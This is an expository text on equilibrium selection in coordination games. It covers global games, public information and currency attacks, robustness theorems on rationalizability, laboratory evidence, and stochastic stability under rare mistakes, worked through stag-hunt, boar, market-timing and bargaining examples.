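With two players, the global game selects the same equilibrium as risk dominance, but in larger groups the two methods can select different ones. Suppose each of n hunters gets 1 from hunting stag if all of them hunt stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare gives x, between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. A hunter should hunt stag if the probability that all the others will is above x. In the global game, a hunter at the cut-off assigns probability 1/n to all the others hunting stag, so the group hunts stag if x is below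 1/n.

Other criteria give different answers because they start from different beliefs about the others. For risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten's constructed prior has each of the others hunting stag independently with probability 1 − x, so stag is risk-dominant if

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x.

Güth's rule amounts to assuming that the other players all hunt stag or all hunt hare, with equal probability. Güth and Kalkofen's theory, which compares the players' resistance to leaving each equilibrium, amounts to assuming that each of the other players independently hunts stag or hare with equal probability. The table gives the value of x below which each criterion selects stag.

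| Criterion | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Güth's rule** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance** | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| **Global game** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| **Güth and Kalkofen** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

Suppose there are three hunters and x is 0.35. Harsanyi and Selten's prior gives a probability of 0.65², or about 0.42, that both of the others hunt stag, so stag is risk-dominant. Güth's rule also selects stag, but the global game leads to hare because 0.35 is above 1/3. If x is 0.45, the probability under Harsanyi and Selten's prior falls to 0.55², or about 0.30, so hare is risk-dominant, and of these three methods only Güth's rule selects stag. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory of 1988 would select stag in both cases because it puts payoff dominance first.

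The global game usefully derives its belief from an explicit account of what the players have seen, but a different account can lead to a very different result. Suppose ten hunters know the usual value of x, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding a hare too good to pass up. They can still plan to hunt stag if x is at most 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, whereas the cut-off in the global game is 0.10. Van Damme and Carlsson concluded that neither kind of disturbance is right in general and that the choice depends on the situation being modelled.

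The equilibrium that the global game selects also maximises the potential, which is 1 − nx if everyone hunts stag and 0 if everyone hunts hare. This is the same comparison as in the minimum-effort game, with x in place of the cost of effort, so Goeree and Holt's experiments offer some support for the global game. But in a version with two effort levels, risk dominance and Güth and Kalkofen's theory make the same predictions as the global game at the costs Goeree and Holt tested in groups of three, so the results don't favour the global game over either.

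### When the shape of the errors matters

The argument extends to many games with more than two actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) allows any number of players and actions, with the actions ranked from low to high. A player finds a higher action more attractive when the others choose higher actions or when the uncertain payoff variable is higher. At extreme values of that variable, the highest or lowest action is dominant. The paper proves that as the errors vanish, only one combination of strategies survives the elimination of dominated choices.

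However, which combination survives can depend on the distribution of the errors. With two players and two actions, a player at the cut-off only needs to know the probability that his partner has observed a higher value than he has, which is 1/2 for any distribution of the errors. With more actions there are several cut-offs, which may lie very close together. A player at one of them has to consider how likely his partner's observation is to fall between two other cut-offs, and that probability depends on the distribution of the errors.

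Frankel and colleagues identify classes of games in which the shape of the noise makes no difference. According to Morris and Shin, these include all two-player, two-action games with two strict equilibria, and two-action games with any number of players in identical positions. The classes also include the minimum-effort game and three-action games between two players in identical positions.

The result can hold even when some players are much better informed than others. Suppose the hunt needs all three hunters, and two of them estimate x far more precisely than the third. These two observe almost the same figure, so the third hunter expects them to act alike and no longer considers zero, one and two stag hunters equally likely. Morris and Shin work through an example that also fits this case. The cut-offs shift very slightly relative to one another, so that each hunter at his own cut-off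 assigns probability 1/3 to both of the others hunting stag. As the errors vanish, all three cut-offs approach 1/3, as they do when all are equally well informed.

Atsushi Kajii and Morris use a more general condition, calling an equilibrium robust if it survives every way of adding a small amount of private information. If a game of the kind Frankel and colleagues study has a robust equilibrium, small errors will lead players to it, whatever the errors' distribution. One sufficient condition for robustness extends risk dominance to larger games. To play their part in an equilibrium, each player needs some minimum confidence that the others will play theirs, and the equilibrium is robust if these minimums add up to less than 1. In the running game, the minimums for hare add up to 2/3, so hare is robust.

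Frankel and colleagues also give an example with two players and four actions in which the selected equilibrium depends on the errors. Carlsson had already found one with three players and two actions. Morris and Shin report from a study with Giancarlo Corsetti and Amil Dasgupta that the same can happen in a currency attack if one large trader faces many small ones. The outcome depends on how precise the large trader's information is compared with the small traders', even when everyone's errors are vanishingly small. To predict whether the currency will fall, one would therefore need to know both the payoffs and who is better informed.

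## When private information does not settle the matter

The uniqueness result depends on players relying mainly on their private estimates. But speculators also see the same news, prices and central bank actions. Anything they all see helps each of them predict what the others will do, and enough shared information brings back several equilibria.

### How much public information is too much

Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, set out the condition for the standard attack model, where θ is again the share of speculators needed to bring down the currency. Each speculator now has two estimates of θ. One is private, with an error of his own, and the other is public, with an error that is the same for everyone. Both errors are normally distributed. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the square of its error's standard deviation. Let αₓ be the precision of the private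 estimates and α_z that of the public one. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the public estimate turns out to be, if and only if

α_z / √αₓ ≤ √(2π), or about 2.51.

In terms of standard deviations, the ratio on the left is σₓ/σ_z², so the private error must be small compared with the square of the public error.

Suppose attacking costs 0.20 and brings in 0.40 if it succeeds, so a speculator should attack if he thinks success is more likely than failure. Write r for the ratio, z for the public estimate and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The currency falls when θ is below a cut-off θ\*, which must satisfy

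Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = r(θ\* − z).

As θ\* rises, the left side rises at a rate of at least √(2π) and the right side at rate r. The two sides can be equal only once if r is at most √(2π), but they can be equal three times if r is larger.

Suppose the public estimate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the standard deviation of the private errors is 0.04, r is 1 and the only cut-off is 0.5, the same as without public information. If it is 0.16, r is 4 and there are three cut-offs, at about 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. A currency with a strength of 0.6 then falls in one equilibrium and holds in the other two, even though each speculator's private estimate is more accurate than the public one.

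Public information has a large influence even when there is only one equilibrium. When r is 1, a speculator estimating θ gives the public figure a weight of only 4%, yet if that figure rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cut-off falls from 0.50 to about 0.43. Morris and Shin offer this kind of effect as an explanation of why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Traders care how others will respond, and they know the others have heard the same statement.

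The uniqueness result concerns very small private errors. If the accuracy of the public estimate is fixed, the ratio falls below 2.51 once the private errors are small enough, and in the limit the public estimate has no effect on the outcome. But the accuracy of the public estimate may also change when private information improves.

### Prices that reveal what traders know

Angeletos and Werning let the speculators trade an asset before they decide whether to attack. In the simplest version, its dividend equals θ. Traders with high private estimates buy more, so the price reflects everybody's information, blurred by random changes in supply that nobody observes. Observing the price is equivalent to receiving a public estimate whose error has a standard deviation of

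σₚ = γσₛσₓ²,

where γ is the traders' aversion to risk and σₛ is the standard deviation of the supply. When private estimates improve, traders act on them more boldly, and the price becomes more accurate at a faster rate than the estimates themselves.

Suppose γσₛ is 5. With private errors of 0.4, the price has an error of 0.8, the ratio σₓ/σₚ² is about 0.63, and there is one equilibrium. Halving the private errors to 0.2 cuts the price's error to 0.2 and raises the ratio to 5, and there are then several equilibria. Shrinking the private noise therefore has the opposite effect in this model to the one it has in Carlsson and van Damme's.

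If the dividend depends on the attack, the price can also have several equilibrium values. A high price discourages speculators from attacking, a smaller attack raises the dividend, and the higher dividend justifies the high price. A similar result holds without any asset if people see a noisy report of how many others are attacking, as depositors might during a bank run. Before Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002, for example, the press widely reported the steady decline in bank deposits and the forward price of the peso.

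These results depend on how prices aggregate information. Angeletos and Werning show that if the dividend is only loosely related to θ, the price stays noisy however good the private estimates are, and the equilibrium is again unique in the limit. But when the dividend depends on the attack, several equilibria remain despite the loose link to θ.

### What a defence or a failed attack reveals

A government's actions can also be informative. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models a policy maker who knows θ and can raise the cost of attacking before the speculators move, at a cost to herself. If the speculators ignore her policy, she has no reason to intervene, and the outcome is the same as in the ordinary global game. In the earlier currency example, the currency then falls whenever θ is below 0.75.

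In other equilibria, speculators hold back if the policy maker raises the cost to a particular level. Suppose reaching that level costs her 0.30, on the scale that measures θ. A government with θ below 0.30 values the currency too little to intervene, while a very strong one faces too small an attack to make intervention worthwhile. Only governments in between intervene, so speculators who see an intervention can infer that θ is in the middle range, and they can all respond by not attacking. The currency then falls only if θ is below 0.30. A different level of intervention would work equally well if speculators expected that one instead, so the policy maker's choice of policy also depends on their expectations.

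Angeletos and colleagues find several equilibria even when each speculator observes the policy with a private error, because what he can infer from it depends on the policy maker's strategy. The equilibrium is again unique if she must set the policy before learning θ. The credit line in the same example would therefore lower the cut-off predictably only if speculators learned nothing from the decision to arrange it.

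Speculators can also gain shared information over time. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, allow speculators to attack again as long as the currency survives. The first round has a unique outcome, in which the currency falls if θ is low enough. If it survives, everyone knows that θ is above that cut-off, and attacking is no longer worthwhile for anyone who expects the others not to attack. An equilibrium with no further attack therefore always exists, and it is the only one if the speculators learn nothing more.

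If speculators keep receiving private information, the good news from the failed attack gradually has less influence on their beliefs. When initial beliefs about θ are favourable enough to the currency, another attack eventually becomes possible, though not inevitable. Periods in which no attack can occur alternate with periods in which one might. The strength of the economy may then determine whether the currency eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

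Private information still rules out some outcomes. For some values of θ, the currency would fall in one equilibrium if everyone knew θ, but it survives in every equilibrium of this model. Unobserved changes in θ between rounds can also restore a unique outcome in a given round, because a speculator with a very low estimate of θ may again find it worth attacking whatever the others do. But Angeletos and colleagues show that if those changes are small, the model still has equilibria close to the original ones.

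### Small changes that select any outcome

Public signals limit the conditions under which noise selects one equilibrium. A more fundamental objection is that other kinds of noise, equally small in one sense, select a different equilibrium. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) illustrates this with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game that is also a stag hunt.

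Suppose x, the payoff when both hunt hare, is equally likely to be 1.8 or 4.2, and only the first hunter learns which. If x is 1.8, a hunter should hunt stag if he is more than 60% confident that his partner will. If x is 4.2, hare is the better choice whatever his partner does. When x is 1.8, the first hunter's radio automatically sends a message to the second hunter. The second hunter's radio confirms it, the first radio confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

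1. If the first hunter learns that x is 4.2, he hunts hare.
2. If the second hunter receives nothing, either x is 4.2, which had a probability of 1/2, or x is 1.8 and the message got lost, which had a probability of 1/4. He therefore believes with probability 2/3 that x is 4.2, and hunts hare.
3. If the first hunter's radio has sent a message and received no confirmation, he thinks it twice as likely that the message got lost as that the confirmation did. He therefore expects his partner to hunt hare with probability at least 2/3, and hunts hare too.

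The same argument applies after any number of messages, so the hunters always hunt hare. Replacing 4.2 with −0.6 makes stag the better choice whatever the partner does. Each hunter in the chain is then at least 2/3 confident that his partner will hunt stag. This is more than the 60% he needs, so both always hunt stag.

In both versions, after a hundred messages each hunter knows that x is 1.8, knows that his partner knows it, and so on for about a hundred layers. The first fifty layers of their beliefs are the same in both versions, and the same as they would be if it were common knowledge that x is 1.8. Yet hare is the only rational choice in one version and stag in the other.

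The theorem generalises this example. For any rationalizable action in a game, such as stag or hare in the stag hunt, we can change a player's beliefs so that this action becomes the only rationalizable one, while keeping as many layers of belief as we like almost the same. The action remains the only rationalizable one after any small enough further change. The theorem assumes that the game has finitely many actions and possible states of belief, and that every action would be dominant in some conceivable circumstances.

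Weinstein and Yildiz agree with Carlsson and van Damme that a game with several outcomes is usually a simplification of some game with only one. But unless we know what the simplification leaves out, we can't tell which outcome that is. One way of adding noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In another example, which Weinstein and Yildiz take from Morris and Shin, the players also have a public estimate whose error shrinks along with the private errors. Each level of noise gives a unique outcome, but a sufficiently optimistic or pessimistic public estimate can make that outcome either of the two equilibria.

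The objection applies to all refinements of rationalizability. If a refinement excludes a rationalizable action, some nearby beliefs make that action the only rationalizable one, and the refinement's prediction fails under those beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz extend the result to repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what he can guarantee himself, some slight change in beliefs makes those payoffs the unique prediction.

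### Which changes in beliefs are reasonable?

One reply is that the beliefs in the radio example are not really close to the original ones. Before anyone learned x, the probability that it was 1.8 was only 1/2. Kajii and Morris require this initial probability to be close to 1, and under that requirement some models still select hare but none selects stag. Weinstein and Yildiz accept the requirement when there really is an earlier stage with known odds that the players share. They think many situations have no such stage, and that the modeller invents one just to describe what the players currently believe.

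Another reply depends on what else the players know about the payoffs. The theorem requires stag to be dominant in some circumstances, which in the hunt means that x could be below 0. If it is common knowledge that a hare is worth something, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare for every possible x, so no change in beliefs about x can make stag the only rationalizable choice. This common knowledge would protect risk dominance in the running example.

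Such restrictions don't always help. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, shows that an action can become the only rationalizable one without ever being dominant. In his example, two people each propose 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 as the amount of a public good, and the average is provided. Both want the average to be as close as possible to an ideal amount, which they don't know. Only 0 and 1 can be dominant. But somebody who is sure the other will propose 0, and thinks the ideal is equally likely to be 0 or 1/4, should propose 1/4 so that the average is 1/8. Similar steps can make each of the other proposals the only rationalizable one, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

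In 2016, Morris, Shin and Yildiz gave a different answer by directly describing the beliefs that make global games work, without assuming a particular process that generates the players' information. The important belief is a player's rank belief, which is how likely he thinks it is that his view of the payoffs is higher than another player's. If players consider every rank equally likely, are confident enough that the others do too, and so on for every level of beliefs about beliefs, there is a unique rationalizable action. With two players and two actions, it is the risk-dominant one.

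The radio messages produce different rank beliefs. At every step, a hunter assigns probability 2/3, not 1/2, to his partner being closer to the start of the chain. If the probability were 1/2, the argument for stag would stop, because a hunter needs to be 60% confident that his partner will hunt stag before he does so himself. The argument for hare would continue, because it requires only 40% confidence that his partner will hunt hare.

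Rank beliefs also explain the effect of public signals. In the attack equilibrium with a cut-off of 0.97, the speculator at the margin has a private estimate of about 1.27. The public estimate is only 0.5, so he suspects his own is too high and expects more than nine-tenths of the others to have lower ones. He therefore expects a large attack and is just willing to join it.

This answer does not refute Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, but it shows that anyone who predicts risk dominance has to defend both the assumption that errors are small and the assumption that players have no reason to think they are unusually optimistic or pessimistic.

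The 2016 analysis covered only finitely many players, while most applications to banks and currencies assume a very large population. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, supply the missing account of beliefs about beliefs for such populations. They show that the condition on rank beliefs still gives a unique outcome without a common prior, a shared set of initial probabilities from which everyone's beliefs derive. They also find that, with strategic complementarities, the equilibrium is unique exactly when every player has only one rationalizable action for each belief he might hold.

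### Games with successive moves

In a game with several stages, a player may never reach some of his choices. Unreached choices don't affect his payoff, so his full plan cannot be strictly better than every alternative in all cases. Earlier authors therefore adapted Weinstein and Yildiz's assumption to such games. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, drops the assumption and asks which predictions survive when players may be uncertain about some features of the game but not others.

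In forward induction, a player who sees an unexpected move continues to assume that the other player is rational for as long as the move allows. For example, when the concert-lover refuses a safe payoff of 1.5, the football fan infers that she is going to the concert. If almost any payoffs are possible, this reasoning excludes nothing, because some payoffs would make any later move rational. Wang shows that if the players know enough about the payoffs to rule such cases out, forward induction can narrow the prediction and still withstand small changes in initial beliefs.

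When there is doubt about whether one player can see the other's move, Wang finds a robust prediction that includes only two actions for each player. The first is the action he would choose if he moved first and the other player saw it. The second is his best reply to the action the other player would choose in that position. In the stag hunt, both are stag. A hunter whose partner could see his choice would hunt stag, since his partner would follow and each would get 4. Uncertainty about who observes what can therefore support the payoff-dominant equilibrium, whereas the private errors in a global game support the risk-dominant one.

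### Do people respond to information as the theory predicts?

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels compared public and private information in a laboratory version of the currency attack. Participants chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid out only if enough others in the group also chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the exact value of a successful attack, and in others each participant saw it with a private error. The theory predicts several equilibria with public information and only one with private information.

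Behaviour differed little between public and private information. Groups settled on cut-offs under both conditions, and it was about equally easy to predict whether they would coordinate. The results therefore give little support to the idea that public information makes behaviour less predictable by allowing several equilibria. With public information, the estimated cut-offs lay between the global-game solution and the payoff-dominant equilibrium, so people attacked more often than the global game predicts. The cut-offs were closer to the global-game solution when information was private. Changes in the payoffs moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, so the global game was a useful guide to the effect of incentives even where its assumption of private information did not hold.

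In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020), Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino varied the precision of private signals and found a more serious departure from the theory. Changes in precision moved participants' cut-offs in the opposite direction to the one predicted. When signals were very precise, behaviour approached the efficient equilibrium rather than the risk-dominant one.

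Szkup and Trevino also asked participants what they expected others to do. People were too optimistic about others' willingness to take the risky action when signals were precise, and too pessimistic when signals were imprecise. In the theory, a player at the cut-off remains unsure what the others will do, however accurate his signal is. The participants' confidence about the payoffs seems to have carried over into confidence about one another.

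## Stochastic stability under rare mistakes

Global games and Harsanyi and Selten's theory rely on players who reason their way to an equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less reasoning and, like Nash's mass-action interpretation, considers a population whose members adapt to experience. In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, Mailath (1998) calls such players naive in that they ignore the effect of their own choices on what others do later and usually overlook that the others are adjusting too. Wallace and Young (2015) explain in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that an equilibrium in this setting is a resting point of the population's behaviour rather than a match between beliefs and strategies.

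Adaptation alone doesn't select an equilibrium in the stag hunt, because a population that starts with hare stays with hare. Around 1990, several researchers added occasional mistakes and asked where the population would spend most of its time if mistakes were very rare.

Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990). Biologists already used the term "evolutionarily stable" for a strategy that does better than any newcomer once nearly everybody uses it. Both stag and hare qualify. If 1% of a population of stag hunters switch to hare, they get 2.99 on average while the rest get 3.96, and a few stag hunters among hare hunters do even worse. But this test covers only a single small disturbance, from which the population recovers. Foster and Young studied a population that chance disturbs all the time, so that several disturbances occasionally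 coincide and carry it from one equilibrium to another. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not approach zero as the disturbances do.

### Ten hunters who sometimes err

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, developed a model in which one can find the stable state by counting mistakes. Suppose ten hunters go out every season in randomly drawn pairs. Each hunter knows how many of the ten hunted stag last season and chooses the best reply to that mix. Stag is the best reply if its share was above 2/3, so all ten choose stag if at least seven did last season, and otherwise all ten choose hare. Without mistakes, they repeat that choice forever.

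Now suppose each hunter independently takes the wrong action with probability ε. The number of stag hunters becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state. Since any number of stag hunters can now follow any other, the long-run share of time spent at each number no longer depends on the starting number.

To leave the hare equilibrium, at least seven hunters must choose stag by mistake in the same season. There are 120 ways to pick seven hunters out of ten, so for small ε the probability of this is about 120ε⁷. Leaving the stag equilibrium takes only four mistakes, because six stag hunters are too few to make stag the best reply. The probability of that is about 210ε⁴. In the long run, the population must move in each direction equally often, so the odds of finding it at stag rather than hare are about

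120ε⁷ / 210ε⁴ = (4/7)ε³.

The exponent is the difference between the two counts. The population spends about 1,400 seasons at hare for every season at stag if hunters err one time in ten, and about 1.7 million if they err one time in a hundred. Hare is therefore the only stochastically stable equilibrium, even though the population occasionally returns to stag.

The same calculation works for any symmetric game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria. In a population of N players with a switching threshold of t, leaving hare takes slightly more than tN mistakes, and leaving stag takes slightly more than (1 − t)N. Hare is harder to leave if t is above 1/2, which is also the condition for hare to be risk-dominant. The number of mistakes needed depends only on best replies, which the landowner's payments to hunters whose partners hunt hare do not change.

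The population must be large enough for rounding not to matter. In a group of three with a threshold of 0.55, leaving either equilibrium takes two mistakes, so both are stochastically stable. The hunters need not all adjust at once, however. If only one reconsidered each season, the mistakes could accumulate over several seasons, but the number needed to leave each equilibrium would still be seven and four.

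Mailath and colleagues find that the payoff-dominant equilibrium is selected when both actions have the same worst-case payoff. Sugden's two-key game is an example, since a player who fails to match gets nothing with either key. If ten people play it, one mistaken press of the £100 key makes that key everyone's best reply. To return to the £10 key, all ten would have to press it by mistake.

### Young's general method

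With more than two equilibria, the population can reach one through another, so comparing two counts is no longer enough. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem for such cases. In his own model, called adaptive play, different people play the game each time. Each looks at a random sample of recent plays, chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. The theorem also covers the ten hunters and many other processes. It identifies the stochastically stable states in four steps:

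1. *Find the recurrent classes.* Ignore mistakes and find every set of states that the process never leaves once inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. For the ten hunters, all-stag and all-hare are the two recurrent classes.
2. *Count the resistances.* The resistance from one class to another is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population there.
3. *Draw the trees.* Choose one class as the root. Draw one arrow out of each of the other classes, so that following the arrows from anywhere leads to the root. Add up the resistances along the arrows, and find the tree with the smallest total.
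4. *Compare the roots.* Repeat this for every class. The stochastically stable states are those in the class whose best tree has the smallest total.

The analysis uses trees because the long-run probability of a state in a Markov chain is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it, in which each tree contributes the product of its arrows' probabilities. An arrow that needs r mistakes has probability roughly proportional to εʳ, so a tree with total resistance R contributes an amount roughly proportional to εᴿ. As ε shrinks, the tree with the smallest total resistance outweighs all the others.

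For the ten hunters, each tree has a single arrow. The tree that leads to hare has a resistance of 4 and the one that leads to stag has a resistance of 7, so the theorem gives hare, as before.

### Games in which the players' positions differ

Adaptive play also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games with two strict equilibria when the players are in different positions. In the earlier example, the second hunter is bad at catching hares, so the thresholds for hunting stag are 2/3 for the first hunter and 1/4 for the second. Suppose each role has its own group of people, and everyone samples ten past seasons.

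The population can leave the hare equilibrium if seven second hunters hunt stag by mistake, which may persuade a first hunter to hunt stag, or if three first hunters make that mistake, which may persuade a second hunter. Three mistakes are therefore enough. Leaving the stag equilibrium takes four, because a first hunter switches to hare after seeing four mistakes and a second hunter only after seeing eight. Once people in one role have changed their behaviour for a few seasons, those in the other can follow without further mistakes. The stag equilibrium takes more mistakes to leave, so it is stochastically stable. It is also risk-dominant.

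In general, with thresholds t₁ and t₂, the share of mistakes needed to leave hare is the smaller of t₁ and t₂, and the share needed to leave stag is the smaller of 1 − t₁ and 1 − t₂. Leaving hare takes a larger share of mistakes than leaving stag exactly when t₁ + t₂ > 1, which is the threshold test for risk dominance. The result requires samples large enough to make rounding unimportant, but small enough relative to the remembered past that two people can see different parts of it.

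Selection also depends on mistakes being chance events that sometimes coincide. Hofbauer's *Equilibrium Selection* analyses a process without chance, in which mutation continually adds players to every action at a rate that gradually falls to zero. In two-player, two-action games with different positions, this process selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the deviation losses, which is the rule Dong and Zhang found for their tracing path. It therefore need not select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

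### A third action changes the answer

With three actions, an equilibrium can risk-dominate each of the others and still not be stochastically stable. Suppose fifty hunters can also hunt boar, which is worth slightly more than in the earlier example. The table gives a hunter's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts boar | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
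| **Hunt boar** | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Boar is payoff-dominant. It also risk-dominates hare, because a hunter loses 2.2 by leaving the boar equilibrium for hare and 2 by leaving the hare equilibrium for boar. Boar risk-dominates stag by a larger margin. If we compared equilibria two at a time, we would select boar.

The hunters again reply to last season's mix, so the recurrent classes are all-stag, all-boar and all-hare. The resistances between them are as follows.

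| | To all-stag | To all-boar | To all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From all-stag** | – | 29 | 13 |
| **From all-boar** | 38 | – | 22 |
| **From all-hare** | 34 | 24 | – |

The entry of 22 for moving from boar to hare is surprising, because the move would take 27 mistakes if only boar and hare were available. Fewer mistakes are enough when the mistaken players hunt stag, because a hare hunter gets 3 from a partner who hunts stag and only 2 from one who hunts hare. With 22 mistaken stag hunters, hunting boar yields 5.2 × 28/50, or about 2.91, and hunting hare yields 3, so everyone switches to hare the next season even though nobody was hunting it.

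Each root has three possible trees. The best tree for hare runs from stag to hare and from boar to hare, with a total of 13 + 22 = 35. For boar, the best tree runs from stag to hare and from hare to boar, with a total of 13 + 24 = 37. For stag, it runs from boar to hare and from hare to stag, with a total of 22 + 34 = 56. Hare has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable, and the odds of boar against hare shrink in proportion to ε² as mistakes become rarer.

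Stag hunting hardly ever occurs in the long run, yet the possibility of hunting stag by mistake reverses the choice between the other two equilibria. The result therefore depends on which mistakes the modeller allows. If hunters never confused a boar with a stag, the boar equilibrium would be more secure.

### Ellison's shortcut

The number of trees grows quickly with the number of equilibria. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, gave a test that often makes it unnecessary to draw them. It compares how hard an equilibrium is to leave with how hard it is to reach, using two measures:

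- The *radius* of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction, which is the set of states that lead back to it without further mistakes.
- The *coradius* is the number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium from the least favourable starting state, by the easiest route.

An equilibrium whose radius is larger than its coradius is the only stochastically stable one. For the ten hunters, hare has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. In the game with the boar, hare has a radius of 24, since the easiest way to leave hare leads to boar, and a coradius of 22, since hare is hardest to reach from boar. The radius is larger in both games, so the test confirms the result without any trees.

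The test also identifies the stochastically stable equilibrium in some games with many actions. Suppose an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below 1/2, meaning that its action is a best reply whenever at least a share p of the population takes it. Moving everyone to that equilibrium requires mistakes by at most about a share p of the population, while moving them away requires mistakes by more than a share 1 − p. In a large enough population, the radius is therefore larger than the coradius, so the equilibrium is stochastically stable. None of the equilibria in the boar example is p-dominant for any p below 1/2, so they needed a closer comparison.

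Goeree and Holt's effort experiment fits this condition. In groups of ten with changing partners and an effort cost of 1/4, the top effort is a best reply whenever more than a quarter of the group choose it. Three mistakes are enough to bring everyone to the top effort, and leaving it takes eight. At a cost of 3/4, the same numbers apply to the lowest effort. The students' efforts moved in the predicted directions, but mostly within a few rounds and from scattered first choices. The experiment therefore does not test the mechanism, because the students never had to escape an established equilibrium through several mistakes made at once.

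Sometimes the radius is smaller than the coradius because the easiest route to an equilibrium passes through another one. Suppose 32 traders each choose to come to market early, at midday or late. Two traders who meet get 5 each if both came early, 6 if both came at midday and 7 if both came late. They get 4 each if their times are one step apart, and nothing if one came early and the other late.

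Leaving the late equilibrium takes 14 mistakes, but reaching it directly from the early one takes 19, so the simple test is inconclusive. The traders could also move from early to midday with 7 mistakes, and later from midday to late with 13. That makes 20 in total, but they need not happen together, because the traders stay at the midday equilibrium in between. Ellison therefore subtracts the radius of each intermediate equilibrium. Midday has a radius of 13, so the corrected total for the route is 7. The hardest starting point is now midday, at 13 mistakes. This is the modified coradius, and since it is below 14, the late equilibrium is stochastically stable.

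The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Young's trees may still be needed when it fails. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, shows how a computer can find the most probable route between two states. If the length of each step is minus the logarithm of its probability, the most probable route is the shortest one, and a standard shortest-path algorithm will find it. The method also covers mistakes that become less likely when more is at stake, in which case counting mistakes is no longer enough.

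### Dividing a surplus

Young also applied the method to bargaining, where the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. Suppose landlords and tenants meet in pairs to divide $10, as in Nash's bargaining model. Each side demands a whole number of dollars from 1 to 9, and if the demands add up to more than $10, neither side gets anything. Every division of the full $10 is a strict equilibrium. People know about past bargains only from samples of them.

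Suppose a convention gives landlords 7 dollars and tenants 3. If a share p of the tenants in a landlord's sample demanded 4 by mistake, he expects 7(1 − p) from demanding 7 and gets 6 for certain by demanding 6, so he lowers his demand if p is above 1/7. If a share p of the landlords in a tenant's sample demanded 8, the tenant compares 3(1 − p) with 2 and settles for 2 only if p is above 1/3. The convention is therefore most likely to change at the landlords' expense, because a dollar is a smaller fraction of what they receive.

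The share of mistakes needed to leave a division of 6 and 4 is 1/6, and for an equal division it is 1/5. If both sides' samples are the same size, the equal division is the hardest to leave, and an easiest way out of any other division leads towards it. Arrows representing these easiest ways out form a tree with the equal division at its root. A tree with any other root must include an arrow out of the equal division in place of the arrow out of its own root. The new arrow has a higher resistance than the one it replaces, so the equal division is stochastically stable.

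When the two sides value money differently, the stable division is the one where a small concession would reduce either side's gain by the same fraction. With small enough steps between demands, this is Nash's bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The players reach it without knowing anything about each other's preferences.

The amount of information each side has also affects the result. Suppose landlords sample 100 past bargains and tenants only 50. The same number of mistaken demands makes up a smaller share of a landlord's sample, so it is less likely to make him give way. The hardest division to leave is now 7 for the landlords and 3 for the tenants, and leaving it takes 15 mistakes.

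The result also depends on the rules of bargaining. In a contract game, both sides get nothing unless they propose exactly the same division. Naidu (2010) reports that the standard model selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in this game, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the division with the largest product of payoffs, so the two approaches can select different divisions. Naidu finds that the evolutionary model also selects the division with the largest product if people depart from the convention only on purpose, to press for a contract they prefer.

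## How long selection takes and how it depends on the mistakes

Counting mistakes shows where a population will spend most of its time in the very long run, but the population may take too long to get there for the prediction to matter. The ten hunters leave the stag equilibrium only when at least four of them err in the same season, and the hare equilibrium only when at least seven do. The table gives the average waits for this group and for larger ones if each hunter errs one time in a hundred.

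| Hunters | Mistakes to leave stag | Wait at stag (seasons) | Mistakes to leave hare | Wait at hare (seasons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 500,000 | 7 | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 7 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 14 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 34 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 67 | 5 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

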